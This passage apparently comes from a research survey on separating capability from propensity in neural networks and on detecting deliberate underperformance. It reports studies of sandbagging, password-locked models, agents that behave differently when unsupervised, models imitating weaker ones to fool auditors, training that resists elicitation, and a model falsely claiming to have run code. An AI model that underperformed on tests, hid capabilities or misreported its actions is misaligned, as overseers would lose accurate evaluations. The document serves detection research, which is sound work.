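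A small EDL isn't enough to show elicitation, because a network that learns nothing also has an EDL near zero. Donoway and colleagues show that this happens when the labels are random. The tester therefore also has to check how much the network improved. EDL depends on the training method too, so two networks can be compared only if they were trained with the same method.

Learning the answer format can also distort the pattern. A model that has to begin every reply with "The answer is" will learn those words quickly, which causes an early drop in bits per example unrelated to the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A robot might need a similar correction if its fine-tuning data gave joint angles in degrees and its original training used radians.

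### Training only a few weights

The tester can also limit how many parameters fine-tuning can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

A hundred parameters of 32 bits each can store at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. That seems far too little to contain a complex skill, so most of the skill was probably already in the rest of the network. A tester could apply the same limit to a chess network or a robot controller, and train equally few parameters in a network with random weights as a comparison.

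When a model easily learns a behaviour through changes to a few weights, this may also reflect a propensity. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that models were already capable of but rarely showed. One model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned it to do this more often, changing only 5% of the weights in an adapter, a small set of weights added for fine-tuning. This produced 64% of the effect of training the whole adapter. It produced 0% of the effect for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had never found in the model.

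The model could presumably write an angry reply, so inability doesn't explain the difference well. It seems to have learned the first behaviour more easily because it already had some tendency towards it. The difference appeared only at intermediate settings, since the models learned nothing when too few weights were trained and learned every behaviour when all of them were.

Learning speed is hard to use as a test of ability because it may also reflect inclination. If a maze agent learns to turn left at blue doors in 10 episodes and to turn right in 100, it may be equally able to do both but more inclined to turn left. Shah and colleagues' definition relies on quick tuning, so someone applying it could mistake that inclination for a difference in capability.

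### Agents that forget before they can show a skill

EDL applies only to supervised fine-tuning, where every example comes with a correct answer. RL has no such answers, so testers usually have to compare how many episodes different agents need to learn a task. That comparison can make a capable agent look incapable, because an RL agent's own actions determine which situations it trains on.

Suppose an agent can navigate the far half of a building but not the near half, where every episode starts. Early in fine-tuning, it therefore trains almost entirely on the near half. The changes to its weights can ruin its ability to navigate the far half before it gets there.

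*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes this happening to a simulated robot arm. The arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object to a new place, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in one episode. Before fine-tuning, it could do the last two tasks but not the first two. With ordinary fine-tuning, it learned the whole sequence no faster than an arm trained from scratch.

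A tester who relied on the comparison with a new network would have concluded that the arm had no useful skills, although it had half the skills it needed. Wołczyk and colleagues then stored situations from the arm's earlier training and penalised it for acting differently in them than it had before. With this change, the arm completed all four tasks in 80% of episodes.

Wołczyk and colleagues found a similar problem in NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon with many levels. Their starting agent had learned by imitating an expert program. It scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score, which never recovered. When they added a penalty for departing from its original behaviour in the situations it encountered, it scored over 10,000. A tester using ordinary fine-tuning would therefore have badly underestimated what further training could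 get from the agent. The result doesn't show that the original agent could already have scored 10,000, because some of the gain was probably new learning.

The penalty for changing behaviour that worked best in NetHack failed with the robot arm, because the arm originally did the first two tasks badly and the penalty preserved that behaviour too. A tester who suspects an agent of underperforming would have the same problem, since the penalty would also preserve the underperformance. The tester should therefore apply it only in situations where the agent already does well.

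In a simulator, the tester can check more directly by placing the agent at the start of each stage before any fine-tuning and seeing what it does. This would have revealed the arm's two existing skills immediately. Wołczyk and colleagues used a similar method to track the forgetting in NetHack, starting episodes on later levels at points the expert program had reached.

### Agents that can no longer learn

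Networks can also lose some of their ability to learn after long training, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This can happen when units stop responding. Many networks are made of units that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes a unit's total well below zero for every input, small changes to its weights don't affect its output. Ordinary training works by finding small changes that help, so it leaves those weights as they are. RL agents may be particularly at risk because the situations they meet and the rewards they expect keep changing as they improve.

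Fine-tuning may then fail to bring out an ability simply because the network barely changes. The comparison with a new network is also unfair, because the new one hasn't lost any of its ability to learn. If a new maze agent learns to reach a blue exit in 10,000 episodes and the old agent takes 20,000, the old agent appears to have had no head start.

To check, the tester could train both agents on an unrelated task that is new to both, such as stepping on coloured tiles in an arbitrary order. If the new agent needs 2,000 episodes and the old one needs 8,000, the old agent learns about four times more slowly in general. It should therefore have needed about 40,000 episodes to learn the blue exit without a head start. It needed half that many, so it may already have had part of the skill. This correction assumes that the slowdown is similar for both tasks, so the tester should try several unrelated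 tasks and see how much the ratio varies.

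## How could deliberate underperformance be detected without language?

A system is sandbagging when it does worse on a test than it could, and not by accident. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) uses the word whether the developers or the system itself caused the underperformance. An agent that improves after retraining may have been sandbagging or may just have learned something, so testers need other evidence.

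Designers can write underperformance into software. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that many of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. The same cars polluted far more on the road. In both an emissions test and a test for dangerous abilities, a low reading suits the maker, even if the product is capable of much more. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the diesel scandal as its real-world example of a system that behaves differently under supervision.

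Training can also build in underperformance. A password-locked model does badly unless the password is present, and this behavior comes from its weights rather than from a rule a programmer wrote.

A system might also choose to underperform, but it would have to recognise the test and have learned some reason to do badly on it. In the best-known examples, researchers gave language models the reason in words. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a study in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematics research and received a notice that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It then did worse, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. A chess network cannot read such a notice, so it would have to acquire through training both the ability to recognise a test and a reason to do badly on it.

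### Learning to behave differently under test

An ordinary X-ray classifier is unlikely to underperform deliberately, because its images usually contain no sign of a test and its training never rewarded a wrong answer. An RL agent could more plausibly do so if it can observe whether it is being tested and its training rewarded it for behaving differently when tested.

Leike and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A yellow tile offers a shortcut. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes. The agent can observe whether the supervisor is there, and if so, it loses 30 points for stepping on the tile. The designers want the agent to avoid the tile in every episode. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), taking the shortcut earns 47 points when the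 supervisor is absent and 17 when the penalty applies.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard kinds of RL agent for a million steps each. Both learned to earn high reward, partly by taking the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. A tester who watched only supervised episodes would be misled about the agents' usual route. Training had punished the shortcut when the supervisor was present and rewarded it otherwise, so the agents could learn this behavior without any plan to deceive.

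Observing the supervisor isn't enough without that difference in reward. *Parenting* (2019) describes agents that learned from human feedback in a similar grid, with the supervisor always present. When the researchers removed the supervisor, the agents still took the best safe route in 96 of 100 trials. In the other four they ran into a wall, which looks more like confusion than an attempt to exploit the supervisor's absence.

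A tester who knows the cue can switch it on and off and measure how much the agent's behaviour depends on it. If the agent always takes the shortcut when alone and never when supervised, its route shows whether the supervisor was there, which is 1 bit of information. If the agent takes the same route in both cases, the route gives 0 bits. However, testers may not know what the cue is.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an experiment by a researcher named Ofria on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same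 inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. It would have passed all of ten independent tests only about once in 1,000 attempts. Instead of repeating the test, Ofria had the system track copying rates in the normal environment and delete any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

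The organisms had no language and no designer who wanted them to cheat. Deleting those that scored well was enough to produce programs that scored below their ability. This is an anecdote, not a controlled experiment, but it is a clear case of underperformance that neither a person nor the system chose. Developers could cause the same effect when training an agent if they repeatedly discarded the versions that did well on a test of dangerous abilities.

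### Which methods need language?

Some detection methods rely on written answers, so they could not be used on Ofria's organisms or a maze agent. Others need language only for setup.

| Method | What the tester does | Does it need language? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Looks for a plan to underperform | Yes |
| Asking | Tells the system to do its best, or asks whether it held back | Yes |
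| Examining scores | Looks for results that honest inability would not produce | No |
| Adding noise | Damages the weights at random and tests again | No |
| Probing | Trains a classifier to recognise deception in the network's internal activity | Not to read the activity, but the main tests used language to produce examples |
| Switching off parts | Disables parts that act differently during underperformance | Not to disable them, but the main test used language to find them |
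| Retraining | Trains the system on the tested task | No, if correct answers or rewards are available |

### Scores that look too bad

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) calculates when an agent would gain by underperforming. The simulated agent chooses one of five actions in each of 50 test rounds. The actions earn an average of 78.4, 54.9, 53, 25 and 2.4 points, and more points indicate more dangerous ability. If the total reaches a limit, the testers shut the agent down. Otherwise they release it, and it can then collect points without restriction for a further period.

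With a limit of 1,000 points, the best strategy is to take the strongest action for about five to ten rounds and then hold back. With a limit of 200, the strongest action would typically reach the limit in three rounds, so the agent has to switch to the weakest action sooner.

The researchers then tested whether scores alone could distinguish this strategy from incompetence, which they modelled as always taking the weakest action. Their test compares how probable the scores are under each explanation. The strongest action scores 90 points with probability 0.75, and the weakest does so with probability 0.01. When the sandbagger would take the strongest action, a score of 90 is therefore 75 times as likely from the sandbagger as from the incompetent agent, and two such scores in a row are 75², or 5,625, times as likely. A round in which both agents would take the weakest action provides no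 evidence.

The test worked almost perfectly with a limit of 500 points but was almost useless with a limit of 100, even when the agent could expect only 100 free rounds after release. The weakest action alone averages 120 points over 50 rounds, so an agent is unlikely to stay under 100 unless it acts incompetent from the start. A stricter safety limit can therefore make sandbagging harder to detect. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from learning how strict the limit is.

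This is evidence about agents without language, but only idealised ones. Dyer and colleagues calculated the best strategy instead of training an agent to find it, and their test requires knowing both that strategy and the likely scores from each action. They also note that a more sophisticated agent might change its strategy to pass the test.

Clinical psychologists use two-choice questions to check whether someone may be faking an impairment. A person who can't answer the questions should get about half of them right by guessing. Guessing would produce 30 or fewer correct answers out of 100 only about once in 25,000 tests, so a person with a score that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

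The same check works on an image classifier with two labels, but a score below chance can have causes other than deliberate underperformance. If a classifier treats one hospital's mark on an X-ray as a sign of disease, and most of the marked X-rays in the test come from healthy patients, it could score below chance.

A system can also underperform without falling below chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small language models to do badly on ten-choice questions in four subjects. None scored significantly below the chance level of 10% in any subject. Llama-3-8B chose option E or F 58% of the time, largely regardless of the question. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points. The other two models mostly ignored the instruction. But when Cacioli told them to choose the least likely answer, their scores fell as low as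 2.4% and 3.0%, so they could avoid correct answers.

In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama suddenly favoured two answer letters when prompted to underperform, and this change was a better clue than its score. A tester could look for similar changes in an agent without language. For example, a robot might use both arms at work but only its left arm in tests. The tester would need records of the robot's ordinary behaviour, and differences in the room or the tasks might explain the change. The paper also warns that a sophisticated model could imitate the normal pattern of answers.

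### Why damage can raise a score

Tice and colleagues damage a network at random and check whether it gets better. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Test the unchanged network and record its score, b.
2. Add a small random number to each weight, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and test the network again.
3. Repeat with more noise, increasing the standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001.
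4. Do the whole series with five different sets of random numbers and record the highest score, m.
5. Divide m by b to get the improvement ratio.

Random damage should rarely improve a network that is already performing as well as it can. A sandbagging network contains both a skill and something that suppresses it, and the damage may break the suppression before it ruins the skill.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network could score 90% but a suppression mechanism lowers its score to 20%. Adding noise reduces the underlying skill to 80% and has a 30% chance of breaking the suppression. If the suppression breaks, the score quadruples from 20% to 80%. With five independent samples of noise, the chance that at least one breaks the suppression is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. The same noise would lower the score of a network without the suppression mechanism from 90% to 80%.

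Tice and colleagues found the expected difference in all 17 comparisons involving language models told to underperform. The best noisy versions scored 1.18 to 10.3 times as high as the unchanged models. When the models had been told to do well, the ratio was 1.00 to 1.14. Some increase is likely even in honest models, because the highest of several hundred test results is partly due to luck.

In another test, Mistral Large was not told to underperform. It had read a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics, and it solved two-thirds of 30 problems. Two noisy versions of the model solved all 30.

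The ratio can be misleading on multiple-choice tests. If a model scores 5% on four-choice questions by avoiding correct answers, noise that makes it guess at random will raise its score to 25%. The ratio is then 5, although the noise has recovered no ability. This effect can't explain the result for Mistral Large, because the problems it was given had no answer choices.

Later results were weaker. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on two sandbagging language models. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models held back and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The ratios overlapped too much to tell the two kinds of task apart reliably. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), two password-locked models scored only about 16% after noise injection but more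 than 50% with other methods.

A tester could add noise to a maze agent or a chess network in the same way, but an improvement would be harder to interpret. If an agent always turns left, even outside tests, and the exit is on the right, noise that makes it turn at random will help it. The tester should therefore repeat the experiment in ordinary conditions. If noise helps only when the agent can observe a sign of testing, sandbagging is a more likely explanation. Testers should run these experiments on robots in a simulator, because noise will make most versions perform worse and may make some dangerous.

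### The auditing game

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published an account of a contest that tested detection methods against a team trying to defeat them. That team prepared five language models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to identify those two. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the contest, gave the second team 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then another 80 with training allowed. The second team could also compare the models with a weaker one that it knew was not underperforming deliberately.

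The first team gave some of the honest models odd habits to make them look suspicious. The table shows how likely the second team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Did its best, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
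| Maple | Did its best, but switched between languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Did its best, but was a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The second team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its figures may exaggerate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

Reading Cedar's answers did not reveal its underperformance, because it had learned to imitate a weaker model closely, including the probabilities that model gave to each possible next word. It made the same sort of mistakes as a weak model. A chess network could hide its strength in the same way. Maia-2 on its beginner setting already imitates weak human players, so its moves alone might not reveal that it can play better on another setting.

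Judging a system by what it ought to be able to do can be misleading. Yew was a copy of the weaker comparison model with extra layers that had no effect. The second team expected more from a larger model, so they found Yew's failures suspicious. A robot controller with a large network but poor training might look suspicious for the same reason.

Changing the instructions was also unreliable. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes after instructions that should have made no difference.

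Probes did better. The second team trained them on the models' internal activity while each model played an honest or a dishonest character. The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives and didn't work on Oak. The team wasn't confident enough in the probes to rely on them.

Training on a single correct example gave the best evidence, but it also caused false alarms. The second team remained suspicious of Baobab because this training improved its score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points. The team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking challenges, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak improved by about 35 points. Giving Oak its password improved it by only 13 points, so the example had probably done more than remove the sandbagging.

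One example can give misleading results, as it did in noughts and crosses. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. Several models scored close to 100%, whether or not they had been holding back. An agent in a maze that never changes could succeed in the same way.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend training models on the tested task as a precaution. This could suit agents without language, since a tester can often reward success without knowing why an agent failed. But it isn't guaranteed to work. Jang, Falck and colleagues found in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that researchers can train language models to resist RL-based elicitation.

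The game can't provide reliable error rates because it involved only ten models, five of them from a practice round, and one detecting team. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model. The first team had also trained them directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to work out when or why to do it. A system that arrived at sandbagging through its own reasoning might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could reveal the sandbagging, or harder, because it could adapt to the tests.

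### Switching off selected parts

Niyigaba and colleagues disabled only selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions in its input, whereas noise damages the whole network. They gave language models the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with a reason to answer incorrectly. They measured which heads' activity varied together in each condition.

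The researchers sorted the heads into groups that tended to act together when the model was answering honestly. During sandbagging, the heads had fewer strong links within their groups. The average loss was small, between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points of all possible links, but it appeared in all four models and with all four ways of forming groups. They then set the output of the heads that had lost the most links to zero, just before the model answered.

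Disabling the selected heads recovered more of the suppressed performance than disabling the same number of random heads did on average, again in all 16 combinations. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points. Training small adjustments to the selected heads, instead of disabling them, raised one model's score on general exam questions from 24% to 71%, slightly above the 68% from fine-tuning the whole network.

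The same adjustments brought the two password-locked models to about 52%. Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, which relies on language, did about as well, reaching 57% on one model and 50% on the other.

To use this method on a system without language, a tester would need another way to change its behavior. The tester could change Maia-2's rating setting, or run a grid-world agent with and without the supervisor present. If the system underperforms in both versions of the test, comparing them may not identify the parts responsible. Many smaller agents have no attention heads, so the tester would have to compare other parts of the network.

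### Using these methods on agents

The procedures for noise, probing and retraining are easier to transfer to agents than their success rates. Tice, Taylor, Niyigaba and their colleagues all worked with language models, so their results don't show how often noise would expose a sandbagging robot controller, or how often a probe would wrongly flag one that wasn't sandbagging. The grid-world agents and Ofria's organisms show that systems without language can learn to behave differently under test, but neither study tested noise or probes.

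Cues that might suggest a test can be easier to find for an agent than for a chatbot. A grid-world agent may receive only a few dozen numbers, so the tester can change each one in turn and see whether the agent's performance changes. It is harder to list every phrase that might suggest a test to a chatbot. A robot with a camera is also harder to test this way, because the laboratory's lighting or floor colour could act as a cue.

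Measuring the system in normal use removes the need to find the cue. Ofria took this approach, and on-road exhaust tests do the same for cars. It works only if the system uses the ability in normal use. A delivery robot that can pick locks may never encounter a locked door on its rounds, so its records would contain no sign of the skill.

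## Can looking inside the network replace asking?

A network can contain information that doesn't appear in any of its outputs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating doors, alarms and other machinery. Its predictive model takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next. The system runs many sequences through the model and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

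The footage might look good because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has taken the diamond and taped a photograph of it over the lens. To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the model presumably has to infer that the photograph will be there. In that sense it contains information about the theft, and one question would be enough to get it if the model could receive and answer questions. It can't, and fine-tuning it on more footage would only make it better at predicting what the camera shows.

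### Training a second network to answer

The developers could attach a second network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions about the vault. Christiano and colleagues call this network a reporter. The developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when people can't tell.

At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" finds where the predictor represents the diamond and converts that into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in the room, the translator would check whether the diamond is at any of them. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions alone. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still there?"

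| What happens | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | No | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two, both reporters have the same loss, and it isn't clear which one training would produce. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes. ARC, the research organisation behind the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

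A wrong answer from the reporter is therefore weak evidence about the predictor. The predictor may have represented the theft correctly while the reporter learned to give the answer a person would expect.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) test one response to this problem on language models in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They describe the evaluator in each training prompt, then ask for answers that would suit a better evaluator than any in training. In one test, the training reward favoured agreeing with users about simple sums. Models trained this way accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training, but three of the nine training runs showed no real benefit. Like requesting a return higher than any in the data, the method depends on how the network extrapolates.

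### Moving the target inside a maze agent

A researcher can also change a network's internal activity and watch how the network behaves, without training anything to answer questions. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

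The agent's propensity to go for the cheese depends partly on how near the cheese is. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, always guessing "cheese" would have predicted the agent's choice correctly 71.4% of the time. A simple model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, was right in 82.4% of the mazes.

About halfway through this network, its activity forms 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Each grid is 16 by 16, and its positions correspond to places in the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which high values tracked the cheese's location. They then removed the cheese, chose a square in the maze, and set the number at the matching position in one channel to a high value. The agent often went towards that square, although they had changed only one of 32,768 numbers and none of the network's weights.

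To measure the effect, the researchers took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route to the square, which makes long and short routes comparable. This averaged 0.647 over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

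These figures aren't success rates. If each move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete the route without a wrong turn 0.647¹⁰ ≈ 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. The average is also higher because it includes squares that the unedited agent already tends to pass through on its way to the corner. The edit worked less well for squares far from that path.

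Even so, the experiment separates the skill of navigating from the choice of target. A single high number can mark a place but can't contain a route through the corridors, so the route must come from the rest of the network, which the edit didn't change. If the agent usually walks past a square containing cheese but goes there after the edit, it was able to reach the square all along, and its usual behaviour reflects a propensity. If it still doesn't go there, the tester learns much less, because the edit may have been too weak.

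It is less clear whether the edit changes what the agent seeks or what it detects. A high value in a cheese-tracking channel may have the same effect as a picture of cheese. Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference in the network's activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector had no effect. Subtracting it may therefore have left the agent just as inclined to seek cheese but unable to detect it.

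### Steering an image generator

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, used steering to look for abilities that a network's normal input couldn't bring out. They trained small image generators that take numbers for colour and size instead of a written description. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles. The test was to draw a small blue circle, which the networks had never seen. The researchers tried three ways of requesting it throughout training, in five separate runs:

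| How they requested a small blue circle | When it worked |
|---|---|
| Normal input | After about 8,000 training steps in some runs, but not at all in others |
| Input with the colour exaggerated | After about 6,000 steps in every run |
| Steering the internal activity | After about 6,000 steps in every run |

Neither steering nor exaggerated input worked before about 6,000 steps, so the network had to learn something before steering could produce the circle. The researchers also took the part that processes the input numbers from a fully trained network and put it into earlier versions of the same network. In runs where the normal input eventually worked, this change let the earlier versions draw the circle from roughly the point at which steering had begun to work. By then, the network seems to have learned to draw small blue circles but not yet to connect the normal input to that skill.

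In a test with photographs of celebrities, the training data included no women wearing hats. The normal input never produced an image of a woman in a hat during two million training steps, while steering began to work after about 500,000. A tester who used only the normal input would have reported that the model could not produce such images.

Park and colleagues compare this to the distinction in cognitive science between competence (having an ability) and performance (using it in a given situation). Calling the failure a propensity is less natural, because the network wasn't choosing large circles over small ones in any obvious sense. Its failure is more like misunderstanding a request. The evidence also comes mostly from simple artificial images, and the researchers already knew which combination they wanted. Finding a hidden ability that nobody had thought to look for would be harder.

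### Giving a Sokoban agent time to think

Some networks can use extra time before acting. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used RL to train a network with a memory to play Sokoban, without giving it a planning program. They then made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level, while it saw the same board and its moves had no effect.

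The extra steps improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while a simpler network with a memory showed no such gain. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, with slightly worse results beyond 16. Adding steps is one of the few ways to make a network "try harder" without language, but it can work only on a network with a memory.

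The effect can be much larger on levels where acting too soon leads to failure. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, designed 200 levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target straight away blocks the corridor, and the agent needs to reach another box at the far end. The agent normally solved none of these levels but solved the vast majority with extra steps, so its normal score of zero was mostly due to acting too soon. On similar levels, it needed no extra steps to solve at least half of those with corridors two squares long, and three extra steps when the corridors were 14 squares long.

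Bush and colleagues trained probes to see what happened during the wait. For every square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These predictions form a map of the agent's plan, and they became more accurate over the extra steps. The maps often showed routes growing backwards from targets and forwards from boxes, which resembles a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues agree that the agent has a plan and improves it, but they found no sign that it compares the values of different plans.

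Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles near the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. When they made it wait six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. This looks like a learned propensity to delay when the plan isn't ready, though the agent often doesn't delay long enough.

Bush and colleagues also got the agent to solve some of the corridor levels without extra time, by editing its plan to include entering the corridor or pushing the first box out of the way. This is weaker evidence of ability than the waiting experiment, because the edit contains part of the solution, while extra time gives the agent no hints.

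### Information that the network doesn't use

The main objection to probes is that they may find information that plays no part in what the network does. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by editing the Sokoban agent's activity to change what each probe predicted, then checking whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. The accuracy column uses the F1 score, which is low if a probe misses many cases or raises many false alarms:

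| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed the behaviour as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Where boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Where the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |

Both kinds of information are readable, but the agent's behaviour seems to depend much more on the first. The 49.3% figure may be an underestimate, because the agent often resisted edits that would have trapped a box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, it rose to 82.5%.

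Bush and colleagues got a very different result for the agent's own movements. They built levels with a short and a long route, then edited the plan to make the agent take the long one. This worked 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the network layer. Edits based on random probes worked 28% to 34% of the time. But Bush and colleagues edited every square on the short route, in levels designed for the purpose, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, in difficult standard levels. A failed edit may have been too small, so it doesn't prove that the information is unused.

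A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. A large enough probe could learn to solve Sokoban from a picture of the board, and its success would reveal nothing about the agent. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. The same concern applies to the probes for 172 chess concepts in Maia-2.

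### Three kinds of control

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training a second probe on random labels. For Sokoban, a researcher could give each arrangement of walls around a square a random direction and keep it fixed. The network has no reason to represent these directions, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The difference between the two accuracies is the selectivity:

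selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a small probe scores 85% on the real task and 30% on the random labels, while a large one scores 92% and 88%. The small probe has a selectivity of 55 points and the large one only 4, so the small probe gives better evidence despite its lower accuracy. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity makes it unclear whether the probe used the relevant information or something else.

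Selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method for identifying parts of speech scored 74.48% when every distinct word had a random label, only 19.80 points below its score with the real labels. Yet another test there suggested that the method itself contributed less to its results than the other methods did to theirs. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activity can't help with random labels. If the activity identifies each word, for example, a probe can use it to look up that word's label.

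Researchers can also design a control for a particular shortcut. The language-model probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might have succeeded just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning the model was. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and the real probes did better in all 50 comparisons. A similar control might have helped with the sandbagging probes that reacted to double negatives.

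Control tasks establish only that information is present in the network. The agent needs to represent the cheese's location to go there deliberately, but it could represent the location and still be unable to plan a route. Control tasks also provide no direct evidence of propensity, because the network may not use the information the probe reads.

Causal interventions test whether the network uses the information. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in the 11 cheese-tracking channels with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the cheese's location, though other features of the maze have some influence. This is evidence about propensity because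 it shows what the agent's choice depends on. An intervention can also show capability if the agent then does something the edit couldn't have supplied, such as finding its way to a new square.

A third control is to train a probe in one condition and test it in another where the network behaves differently. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They trained probes only on Alice's examples, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to predict either one. On Bob's examples the two differ, so the tester can see which one the probe learned.

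The probes mostly still tracked the correct answer, especially in the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues measured how often a probe ranked a true statement above a false one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When they trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, which means it ranked the true statement higher a little under 80% of the time. They also tested probes with random weights, because some of these do well by luck.

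This control comes closest to separating capability from propensity. The model had the information needed for a correct answer but tended to give a wrong one. The same design could work without language. A researcher could train a maze agent to avoid the cheese whenever the walls are red, train a probe for the cheese's location in mazes with blue walls, and then test the probe in mazes with red walls. If the probe still finds the cheese, the agent's failure to detect the cheese can't explain why it stays away.

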